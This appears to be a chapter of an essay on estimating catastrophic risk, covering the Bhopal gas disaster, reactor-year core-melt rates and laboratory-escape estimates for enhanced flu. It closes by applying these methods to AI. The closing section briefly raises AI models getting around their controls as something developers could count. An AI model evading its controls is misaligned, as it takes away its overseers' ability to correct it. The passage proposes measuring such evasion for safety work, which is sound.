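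If a pathogen does not spread between people, the number of casualties from an escape depends on how much is released, where the wind carries it and how many people live there. The same is true of poisonous gas from a chemical plant. When anthrax escaped from the Sverdlovsk plant in 1979, the area downwind was not especially crowded.

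## Bhopal: one plant inside a worldwide industry

The Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh in central India, was upwind of a very crowded area. Shantytowns stood against the plant's wall, and the railway station was less than two kilometres away. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of a poisonous chemical escaped from one tank and drifted over people asleep in their homes. The accident killed more people than any other at a chemical plant.

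### Why the tank was full

The chemical was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a colourless liquid that boils at about 39°C. Its vapour is heavier than air and damages the eyes and lungs. MIC is an intermediate, which a factory makes in one step of a process and uses up in the next, so farmers never bought it. Workers at Bhopal made MIC from phosgene and methylamine, then turned it into an insecticide called Sevin.

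The plant did not have to store so much MIC, or even make it. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) explains that combining the same raw materials in a different order produces Sevin through a less toxic intermediate, though at a higher cost. Large German and Japanese companies refused to keep MIC in big tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*.

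*Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) describes how the stock built up. Union Carbide India Limited, just over half owned by the American Union Carbide Corporation, at first only diluted concentrated pesticides at Bhopal. It later added units to make Sevin from scratch. In 1981 the parent company suggested importing the MIC instead, but the Indian government refused because it had approved the project for the sake of local production. Meanwhile, farmers were switching to cheaper pesticides. By the autumn of 1984 the plant was running at about a fifth of its capacity and was up for sale.

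That October, workers used up the remaining phosgene and methylamine by making about 62 tons of MIC. They put about 40 tons in tank 610 and the rest in tank 611, planning to draw it off a ton at a time. Then riots broke out after the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and a curfew kept many workers at home. Tank 610 also failed to hold the pressure needed to empty it, so its contents sat there for six weeks.

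### The night of the release

Union Carbide first estimated that 450 to 900 litres of water got into tank 610, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. MIC reacts with water and gives off heat. The heat set off a second reaction, in which MIC molecules joined in threes and released much more heat. Iron from corroded metal sped up the second reaction. The temperature climbed to about 200°C and the remaining liquid boiled.

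By 11 p.m. the pressure in the tank had risen well above its earlier level, but it was within the range that operators considered normal. Workers smelled gas half an hour later, found a small leak and discussed it over their tea break. By 12.30 a.m. the pressure was far above the safe limit. The control room operator went out to the tank, heard it rumbling and felt heat through the concrete above it. A safety valve had opened, and gas poured out of the vent stack for about two hours.

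The plant had several safeguards against this. The table combines the findings of Peterson, the French ministry and Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C so that reactions start slowly | Off since June |
| Fill limit | Keep each tank no more than half full | Tank 610 more than 80 percent full |
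| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Already held about a tonne |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Soda failed to flow; too small for this release |
| Flare | Burn gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service for repairs; too small for a major leak |
| Water spray | Dilute the gas | Working, but could not reach the top of the stack |

Macleod, a chemical engineer, believes that working safeguards could have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. This is more convincing for the refrigeration than for the scrubber or the flare, which a full tank would probably have overwhelmed. In its 1985 report, quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide*, Union Carbide put the tank's temperature at 15 to 20°C and acknowledged that colder MIC would have given operators considerably more time.

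Outside the plant, the sirens stopped after a few minutes. By the time they sounded again, at about 2.30 a.m., nearly all the gas had escaped. A weak wind carried it along the ground towards the shantytowns, and many people ran in the same direction as the cloud. Macleod thinks many of them might have survived if they had held a wet cloth over their nose and mouth and either stayed indoors or moved across the wind. Nobody had told them this, and the company's medical officers played down the danger when doctors called.

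There had been plenty of warnings. A phosgene leak killed a worker in December 1981, and an MIC leak poisoned about 20 more the following month. In a 1982 safety audit, American engineers from Union Carbide listed corroded pipes, leaks and poorly trained staff. The company then cut maintenance and training further because the plant was losing money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small AI accidents to help firms prevent large ones, but that can happen only if a firm is willing to pay for the repairs.

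### Maintenance or sabotage

Investigators agree that water started the reaction but disagree about how it reached the tank. The official Indian inquiry concluded that the water came from routine maintenance. Workers were washing out clogged pipes more than 100 metres away, and nobody had inserted the metal plate that should have sealed off the line. Water then backed up through a shared pipe and through valves that were open or leaking.

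Experts working for Union Carbide replied that the water had too little pressure to get that far and that closed valves would have blocked it. Investigators also found no water when they drilled into the pipe two months later. Macleod answers that the heat of the reaction could have cleared the pipe, or the water could have drained out through leaking joints.

Union Carbide maintains that the leak "could only have been caused by deliberate sabotage", although its first report had left open whether someone let water into the tank by accident. Arthur D. Little, an engineering consultancy hired by the company, argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose directly to the tank, citing a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. The workers on shift denied it. S. Varadarajan, who led the Indian inquiry, noted that safety manuals from the plant did not mention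 the danger of mixing water with stored MIC. He asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*.

Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, explain why workers used water near MIC. To save money, the Indian company had built the tanks' vent pipes from ordinary steel instead of stainless steel. A constant flow of nitrogen was supposed to keep the pipes dry. When the transfer pumps proved unreliable, operators began using nitrogen pressure to push MIC out of the tanks, which meant closing the vents and interrupting the flow. Damp air got in and rusted the pipes, and the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that clogged them. Workers washed the solid out with water. Bloch and Vaughen suspect that such a deposit kept a valve on tank 610 from closing, and that flushing this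 valve directly would have been enough to start the disaster.

Their explanation could account for a hose near the tank without a saboteur. The evidence overall favors the maintenance account, but the exact route of the water will probably never be known. The Indian government kept outside investigators away from the site and from key witnesses, and the few interviews they obtained came more than a year later. Even if Union Carbide is right about sabotage, the tank was just as hazardous, because one angry employee with a hose could kill thousands of people.

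### How many people died

In a city of about 900,000, the gas reached more than 570,000 people, according to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024). Their doses varied widely. Models described in *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* put the concentration above 25 parts per million in the worst-affected areas and below 1 in the least affected.

The authorities counted 1,754 deaths in the first three days, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Beyond Belief*. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths in all, and official records now list 5,295. Amnesty International believes that as many as 10,000 people died in the first three days and more than 22,000 in total.

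These numbers differ partly because officials counted only documented deaths. Rediff (2011) reported that a state minister said the government had relied on medical certificates, while a survivors' leader said families had filed 15,274 death claims. Many victims died at home or in the street and never saw a doctor. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* cites accounts of more than 7,000 bodies burned on five pyres and of army trucks taking others to mass graves. Nobody made a proper count, but the official figure for the first days is very likely too low.

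The later deaths are harder to estimate. Amnesty International's *Summary of "Clouds of Injustice"* (2004) put them at 15,000 or more, in addition to about 7,000 early deaths. As with cancers after Chernobyl, a doctor usually cannot tell whether the gas caused a particular death years later. Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005) notes that researchers also lost track of many survivors who moved away.

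A rough calculation shows that Amnesty's total is plausible. The organisation cites a 2018 study that found a death rate 28 percent higher among exposed people. If 7 in every 1,000 people would otherwise have died each year, then

570,000 × 0.007 × 0.28 = about 1,100 extra deaths a year,

or more than 20,000 over two decades. But the exposed districts were poor to begin with, and poverty may explain some of the difference.

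### The settlement and the site

India sued Union Carbide for $3.3 billion in 1986 and settled for $470 million in 1989, without consulting the survivors. The settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but officials eventually recorded almost 528,000 minor injuries. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives a total of 573,485 victims by October 2022. The settlement therefore amounts to about $820 per victim before interest.

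In 2010 the Indian government asked for more compensation. The Supreme Court of India, in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), refused because the government had not alleged fraud and the law provided no way to increase a valid settlement. The judges also criticised the government for never buying the medical insurance that an earlier ruling had required for people who might fall ill later. Also in 2010, a Bhopal court convicted seven Indian managers of causing death by negligence, but by 2024 none had served a prison sentence.

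Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001. Dow's *Bhopal* stresses that it never owned or ran the plant and that the state government now controls the site. Amnesty International argues that Dow took on Union Carbide's liabilities along with its assets. Contractors removed 337 tonnes of waste in January 2025 and had burned it by June, according to Prokerala's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Amnesty says thousands of tonnes were still buried in and around the plant in 2024. In December 2026 the state asked the public for ideas about the site's future, including a memorial. Malviya (2026) reports in *Bhopal gas tragedy* that survivors' groups want an independent study of the contamination first.

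### Two kinds of risk in one industry

By 1984 people used synthetic chemicals almost everywhere, and much of the harm was adoption-proportional, meaning it grew with their use. Broughton cites estimates of 3 million pesticide poisonings a year worldwide and at least 22,000 deaths a year in India. That annual death toll in India is about the same as Amnesty's estimate of the total number of people Bhopal has killed.

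Pesticide sales were a poor guide to the danger of the tank at Bhopal, a concentrated hazard inside the same industry. In the years before the disaster, falling demand for Sevin led managers to halve the number of workers on each shift in the MIC unit and neglect repairs, and the tank was filled as part of preparations to sell the plant. A forecaster who judged risk by adoption would have expected the plant to become safer as demand fell.

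Classifying individual hazards is therefore more useful than classifying whole technologies. Even electricity supply includes large dams, which can fail catastrophically. Comparing AI to the chemical industry could support an expectation of slow, visible harm if the comparison is to spraying crops, or of sudden catastrophe if it is to storing methyl isocyanate (MIC).

A growing chemical industry usually builds more tanks, just as a growing nuclear industry builds more reactors. But engineers and regulators decide how much poison each tank holds.

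### Keeping less of the dangerous substance

The British engineer Trevor Kletz had argued since the 1970s that companies should avoid holding large dangerous stocks instead of relying on equipment to contain them, an approach known as inherently safer design. Scrubbers and flares protect people only while someone maintains them, but a tank that holds one tonne cannot release forty tonnes even if that equipment fails. Bhopal's engineers could have made methyl isocyanate (MIC) only as fast as the next step used it, or made the pesticide Sevin by the other route, which does not use MIC.

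But smaller stocks have drawbacks. When one unit breaks down, the next soon has to stop. Reducing a hazard in one place can also move it elsewhere. The Bhopal plant, for example, began making its own MIC partly to avoid bringing it in by lorry and rail.

Companies adopted the idea slowly. Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, also made MIC, with better equipment than Bhopal had, but a string of smaller gas leaks there in 1985 made national news and led to a government investigation. An explosion near an MIC tank killed two workers in 2008. Bayer, which then owned the plant, stopped making MIC there in 2011, more than 26 years after Bhopal.

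The United States passed a right-to-know law in 1986 that makes companies tell local emergency planners and the public which hazardous chemicals they store. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later created the Risk Management Program under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The program requires plants that hold more than a set amount of certain substances to prepare for accidents, including the worst case. In 2024 the EPA also required some plants to study safer technologies and alternatives.

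That requirement may not last. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. In February 2026, its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed changes to several parts of the rule, including the safer-technology studies. According to AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the agency wants to reduce the burden on companies and remove duplicate requirements. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule by the end of the year. If the EPA drops the studies, companies will still have to plan for a leak, but fewer will have to consider whether they need the dangerous stock.

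Europe's first Seveso Directive predates Bhopal. It followed a 1976 dioxin leak in Seveso, Italy, and European governments have since tightened the rules, which cover sites that hold at least a threshold amount of a dangerous substance. For MIC the threshold is 0.15 tonnes, and the Bhopal release was about 267 times that amount. India passed an Environment Protection Act in 1986 and later added rules on chemical emergencies, which *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* links to the disaster.

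### Did serious accidents become rarer?

The evidence that these measures worked is thin. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* covers 105 major industrial incidents between 1971 and 2010, 28 of them from 1981 to 1990. The other three decades averaged about 26 each, so the 1980s were not unusually bad. The list also includes Chernobyl, so it is not limited to chemical releases.

No chemical accident since 1984 has killed as many people as Bhopal. Like the absence of nuclear war since 1945, this is weak evidence of safety, because 42 years without another such accident would be unsurprising even if the chance of one were 2 percent a year. World industry grew greatly between 1971 and 2010, so a fairly steady number of accidents would probably mean that plants had become safer. To test that, researchers would need to know how many plants were running and for how long.

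## Estimating the chance of catastrophe per reactor-year and per laboratory-year

Researchers calculate the accident rate for nuclear power by dividing the number of accidents by the total number of reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and researchers can add these up because they know when each power reactor started and stopped. A laboratory-year is the same unit for a laboratory, but the records of laboratories and their accidents are much worse.

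Engineers can also estimate an accident rate before any accident has happened. They estimate how often each part of a plant fails, then calculate how often combinations of these failures would cause a disaster. For new reactor designs, the calculated rates are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the rate at which reactor cores have melted.

### Multiplying small chances

Engineers call the calculation from parts probabilistic risk assessment. It uses fault trees, the method behind one of the estimates of accidental nuclear war. If a disaster requires several systems to fail in the same year, and the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their chances together. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes an early example from 1966. General Electric reasoned that its reactors had three major subsystems, that each would fail once in a hundred years,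 and that a catastrophe required all three to fail:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in a million per year.

The first systematic study was the Rasmussen report of 1975, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored. Its analysts added up the probabilities of many paths to a core melt and estimated about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. In 1978, the year before the core at Three Mile Island melted, the Commission announced after a critical review that it did not regard the report's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

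Regulators still use this method to set targets. The Commission's goal for core damage, meaning melting or serious failure of the fuel, is a calculated rate below one in 10,000 reactor-years. The French company Areva calculated a far lower rate for its EPR design, one in 1.4 million reactor-years, and the American company Westinghouse calculated one in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave a figure of one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

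Multiplying chances gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Raju illustrates the problem with Fukushima Daiichi, which had 13 backup diesel generators. Suppose that each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. Any of the 13 could be the lone survivor, so the chance of losing exactly twelve would be

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 = about 0.00000000001,

or once in 85 billion years. The tsunami of 2011 knocked out twelve of them at once.

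Now suppose that a wave high enough to flood the generators reaches the site once in 1,000 years. The yearly chance of losing all twelve generators is then at least one in 1,000, and adding a hundred more on the same low ground would not reduce it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They have known about the problem for decades and include common causes in their fault trees, but they have to think of each cause and estimate how often it occurs. Backup equipment removes the ordinary ways for a plant to fail, so most of the remaining risk comes from events that analysts overlooked or thought too unlikely to matter.

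### Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

To check the calculated rates, Raju counted the commercial reactors that had suffered a significant meltdown of fuel by the end of 2012. He found eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (in 1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, one at Greifswald in East Germany (in 1989) and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors had by then run for 15,247 reactor-years, so

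15,247 / 8 = one core-damage accident in about 1,900 reactor-years.

The Poisson formula can show whether a much lower rate could have produced so many accidents by bad luck. It gives the chance of exactly n independent events when the expected number is λ:

P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is the accident rate multiplied by the reactor-years, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. At a rate of one in a million, λ would have been 0.015, and the chance of eight or more accidents would have been about one in 14 billion billion. The three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all. Counting them as one accident reduces the total to six, and the chance of six or more is still only about one in 58 trillion.

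A rate of one in a million is therefore untenable for the reactors the world has run so far, but manufacturers make their claims about new designs. Raju tries to account for this by assuming that safety improves steadily with experience, and he still finds the claims almost impossible. But he assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first ones, while the manufacturers' figures imply designs 700 to 5,000 times safer than the historical average, so his assumption nearly guarantees his conclusion. The accident record is a good reason to distrust the method that produced the new figures, but we cannot use it to measure the safety of designs that have hardly operated.

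Operating experience will not establish the accident rate soon either. If T reactor-years pass without an accident, the upper limit on the rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/T per reactor-year, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. Confirming a rate below one in a million per reactor-year would take 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 7,000 years of running today's 415 reactors. The Rasmussen report called it significant that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a meltdown, but by the same rule that record excluded only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year.

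Raju also argues that the industry does not believe its own calculated accident rates. India's 2010 liability law lets the operator recover some compensation, up to about 25 billion rupees, from a supplier whose faulty equipment causes an accident. If accidents happened once in 10 million reactor-years, fair insurance against the whole amount would cost 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, less than $50 at the time. Foreign suppliers refused to sign contracts on these terms. Raju acknowledges that they may have feared a future government would ignore the limit after a disaster, but even then their expected losses should have been small if the calculated rates were right.

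Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, estimate a lower rate than Raju. They count four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years through 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima, which they treat as a single accident. Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 percent interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

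The two estimates differ mainly in what they count. Fukushima counts as three events in an estimate of how often reactors melt down, but as one in an estimate of how often nuclear disasters happen. The second estimate should probably also leave out accidents that harmed nobody outside the plant. Raju lists five large releases of radioactive material, including Three Mile Island, where very little iodine escaped. Excluding Three Mile Island and counting Fukushima once leaves two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in about 7,600 reactor-years.

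### Fifteen years without another meltdown

No power reactor has suffered core damage in the fifteen years since Fukushima. With about 415 reactors in operation, that is roughly 6,200 reactor-years. This record is a fair test of the researchers' accident rates because they fixed them before most of those years had passed. Under a Poisson model, the chance of no accidents is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of accidents over the period.

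| Rate | Expected accidents, 2012 to 2026 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,906 (Raju) | 3.3 | 4% |
| One in 2,541 (Raju, with Fukushima as one accident) | 2.4 | 9% |
| One in 3,700 (Rose and Sweeting) | 1.7 | 19% |
| One in 13,548 (the low end of their interval) | 0.5 | 63% |
| One in 20,000 (Rasmussen report) | 0.3 | 73% |
| One in a million (about what manufacturers calculate) | 0.006 | 99% |

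The years without a core melt are evidence against the highest estimated rates, though not decisive evidence. They barely help to distinguish the Rasmussen report's figure from the manufacturers', because a core melt was unlikely at either rate. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) warned that more than one core melt could occur within a decade. None did, but at their estimated rate the chance of a decade without one was about 30 percent.

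Adding the new reactor-years lowers both estimates. Raju's count of eight accidents now gives a rate of about one per 2,600 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting's count of four gives one per 5,200, with an interval from one per 2,000 to one per 19,000. Rasmussen's analysts were wrong to be confident, but their estimate now falls only just outside that range. At one per 5,200, a fleet of 415 reactors would have a core-damage accident about every twelve years.

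An average over sixty years overstates the current danger if operators have learned from their accidents. Core melts are too rare to show whether they have, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at smaller accidents. In a list of 16 power-plant events from the *Guardian* newspaper, the rate stayed at about one in 1,000 reactor-years, with no sign of learning. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell from ten per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to four in 2010, a modest gain given that the industry's operating experience had grown 150-fold. But both lists must miss many events, since the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a full history. Sovacool's list has three and a half times as many accidents in the United States as the rate elsewhere would predict, perhaps only because Americans report more of them. If reporting also improved over the years,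 the lists would understate how much operators learned.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) includes some of the industry's answers to this kind of criticism. Specialists in risk assessment reply that most studies cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so we should expect a gap between their results and the total accident rate. This is a fair defence of many studies, and some government studies of existing American and German reactors gave rates as high as one in 2,900. It does not apply to the figures for the EPR and the AP1000, because Areva and Westinghouse say that theirs include external hazards.

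Others in the industry object that engineers change reactors after each accident, so the historical record comes from plants that no longer exist. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators trained on full simulators of their own control rooms and used plant-specific risk assessments to find weak points. Since Fukushima, designers have tried to keep reactors cool for long periods without outside power or generators. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers routinely face changing risks and still find stable patterns. In their data, the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell until about the time of Chernobyl and has since stayed level, at two or three per 1,000 reactor-years. So the industry probably did learn, mostly before 1986, but the accident rate doesn't measure how severe the accidents are.

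### One accident that cost more than all the others

Wheatley and colleagues listed 174 accidents at nuclear sites since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including evacuation, clean-up, lost electricity and $6 million for every death. Fukushima, at about $165 billion, made up nearly 60 percent of the total cost. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning the few largest events account for most of the harm.

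For accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the data fit a simple rule known as a Pareto distribution:

chance that an accident costs more than x = ($20 million / x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller value means a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimate it at about 0.55. By this rule, 28 percent of these accidents cost more than $200 million, 8 percent more than $2 billion and 2 percent more than $20 billion. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an accident only three and a half times rarer, so the biggest accidents add more to the expected loss than all the smaller ones. If the rule held without limit, the expected loss would be infinite, as it is for any such distribution with a tail index of 1 or less.

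In practice, an infinite mean implies that past losses are a poor guide to the average, because a single new accident can change it greatly. The average cost of the 174 accidents is about two and a half times as high with Fukushima included as without it. Since no accident can cost an infinite amount, the average also depends on the largest accident that the analyst thinks possible. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima did. They give $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher, although an exponent of exactly 0.55 produces about $4 billion in that case.

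The exponent is an estimate from only 59 accidents, and earlier studies put it between 0.6 and 0.8, which still gives an infinite mean. The costs also depend partly on political choices, since evacuating more people makes an accident more expensive. A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, so the damage must have an upper limit, though Wheatley and colleagues point out that some reactors are fairly close to New York and Zurich.

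Safety improvements may have affected small accidents more than large ones. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier. Someone tracking only the median would have concluded that safety had improved greatly in the decades before the industry's most expensive accident.

The harm from laboratory escapes is at least as concentrated. Five of the 70 known escapes account for 99.9 percent of the recorded infections and deaths, mostly because of the 1977 influenza.

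### Fourteen laboratories over five years

The most useful laboratory estimates concern experiments that make bird flu spread through the air between mammals, usually ferrets. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite the biosecurity researcher Lynn Klotz, who estimated that 14 laboratories were doing such work in 2017 and that the chance of at least one release into the community over five years was 15.8 percent.

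The calculation needs only one rate. If each laboratory has a yearly chance p of a release, then N laboratories working for Y years have

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y).

Fourteen laboratories over five years make 70 laboratory-years. Cohen and colleagues give p as 0.003, which would lead to 19 percent, not 15.8. The difference is due to rounding. Klotz (2019), in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, used American reports of accidents with dangerous pathogens from 2003 to 2017. He found ten infections that nobody had noticed or reported before the worker went home, in 4,067 years of operation by registered facilities:

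p = 10 / 4,067 = 0.00246

1 − (1 − 0.00246)⁷⁰ = 15.8 percent.

The choice of data affects the estimate far more than the rounding does. Klotz also had incident reports from the National Institutes of Health, which recorded 13 such infections in 458 to 812 facility-years. On those figures, the chance of a release in five years is 68 to 87 percent. But the reports cover only institutions that had reported at least one incident, and some of these first reported because of an infection, so the rate is probably too high for laboratories in general. His lower rate is probably too low, because the 4,067 facility-years include many facilities that did no work at biosafety level 3. The ten infections came from bacteria such as *Brucella*, which hardly ever spread between people, and none involved a virus. In 2012 Klotz estimated a 50 percent chance of an escape within five and a half years, but according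 to Undark he now calls that estimate out of date.

To estimate how often a release leads to an outbreak, Cohen and colleagues simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 980 other people and infected one worker with a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of 50 or more people within 100 days in 42 percent of the simulations. Testing the workers once a week reduced this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers isolated. Testing them five times a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 percent.

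Combining the 42 percent with Klotz's rate gives about a 7 percent chance of such an outbreak over the five years. This assumes the altered bird flu would spread among people as well as SARS-CoV-2 did, but nobody knows whether it would. For a pandemic, Klotz used a 15 percent chance per infection, from the middle of a range of 5 to 40 percent, which gives a 2.4 percent chance over the five years.

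The expected death toll is even less certain. *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (Klotz, 2020) estimates 18,450 to 36,900 deaths per laboratory-year if the virus is as deadly as the 1918 influenza, but only 107 if it resembles seasonal influenza, with the same accident rate in both cases. As with Fukushima, the average depends almost entirely on the worst event the analyst is willing to consider.

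### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

In 2014 the American government paused funding for some of these experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a calculation much like Klotz's. Four laboratory infections in 2,044 laboratory-years gave a rate of 0.2 percent. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection would spread worldwide, and got a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. They put the deaths in such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The lower number seems to be a slip. They assumed that at least 24 percent of 7 billion people would catch the virus and at least 1 percent of those would die, which gives about 17 million deaths.

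The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made one of the first H5N1 strains to spread between ferrets, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports but adjusted for the precautions in his own laboratory. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every adjustment.

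| Fouchier's step | His figure | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection | Under 1 in 70,000 per worker-year, as no reported infection involved a virus | Zero cases do not prove so low a rate |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times safer | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 65% fewer infections | Many workers behind the starting rate already had such protection |
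| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% fewer infections | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Patients shed less virus | 100 times less spread | 5 to 8 times is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 times less spread | Someone has to notice the infection |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Half the spread | The experiments were meant to reveal the danger to people |

Multiplying Fouchier's figures together gives less than one infection in a million years among the ten people with access to his laboratory. An infection that spreads to someone else would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, is over 3 million times higher than Fouchier's rate for an infection that spreads.

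Fouchier's calculation has the same weakness as the one for Fukushima's generators. If a worker catches the virus without noticing, the drugs and the quarantine both fail for the same reason. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the overall spread by more than a factor of ten, however strictly the laboratory enforces it. Someone could also carry the virus past every precaution by mistake. In three incidents the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless.

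Fouchier was right that an average over all kinds of laboratories may not describe his own, which was better equipped than most and may well be ten times safer. But the absence of reported virus infections only weakly supports a lower starting rate. Dividing 3 by the number of years observed gives an approximate upper limit on the rate, so no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 percent, only slightly below the 0.2 percent he was disputing.

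Official estimates have also varied, though by a factor of hundreds rather than millions. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes two government estimates for an animal-disease laboratory planned for Kansas. The first implied about a 70 percent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection over the laboratory's 50-year life. The second put the chance at 0.11 percent. The National Research Council reviewed both and criticised the second for optimistic assumptions about human error and for its treatment of failures that depend on one another. A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all US research like the bird flu experiments at 0.002 to 0.1 percent.

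The estimates based on counting are more trustworthy because they at least include mistakes people actually made. Their figures for how often workers in ordinary laboratories become infected are probably right to within about a factor of ten. Their figures for what happens after an infection come from models and are much less certain.

### Can anyone do this for AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class. They also say that the chance of a catastrophe cannot be calculated from its causes, because no theory connects a model's properties to that chance. They conclude that only personal judgments remain, and that governments should not base policy on them.

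The history of reactor and laboratory estimates mostly supports doubts about similar estimates for AI. Reactor engineers had well-understood physics and thousands of reactor-years of experience, yet some of their estimates were far too low. Fouchier and his critics started from the same accident reports but produced estimates that differed by a factor of millions. AI developers have much shorter records and replace their models far more often than power companies replace reactors, so even a careful count would mix very different systems.

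But the lack of a reference class does not make the probability of an AI catastrophe low. If ten developers each ran frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, those 40 developer-years would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3/40, or 7.5 percent, per developer. At that rate, the ten developers together would cause a catastrophe about every sixteen months. That rate may be implausibly high, but a few safe years cannot rule it out.

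The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to accept that the overall probability is unknown and measure the parts of it that people can measure. Klotz had no useful count of pandemics from laboratories, so he counted infected workers. Rose and Sweeting had few core melts to study, so they used smaller accidents to test for learning. AI developers could similarly count how often a model gets around its controls, or how often a safeguard fails to stop a simulated attack. These events are common enough to count, and the counts could show which safeguards work and whether they are improving. Risk assessment has likewise been most useful to reactor engineers for finding the weakest part of a plant.

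Governments also have to decide on precautions without a reliable probability of catastrophe. If a precaution costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the precaution pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance by more than one in 10,000. Judging whether the evidence makes a reduction of that size plausible is easier than agreeing on the chance itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that this reduction is also a guess, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify any precaution. Measurements of safeguards can narrow the guess for the early steps towards a catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the last step, from a failed safeguard to mass harm, is still a guess, because there are no cases to count.

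## What the cases share and where they differ

The 1975 Banqiao dam disaster weakens the contrast between electricity, the usual example of a technology whose effects come slowly, and nuclear weapons, reactors, pathogen laboratories and chemical plants. The Chinese government had built the dam, in Henan province, for flood control, irrigation and electricity. It collapsed in a typhoon that August, and 61 other dams failed in the same storm. *The Banqiao and Shimantan Dam Failures* (Graham, 2010) gives estimates of 26,000 to 230,000 deaths, more than from any other dam failure.

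### The "iron dam"

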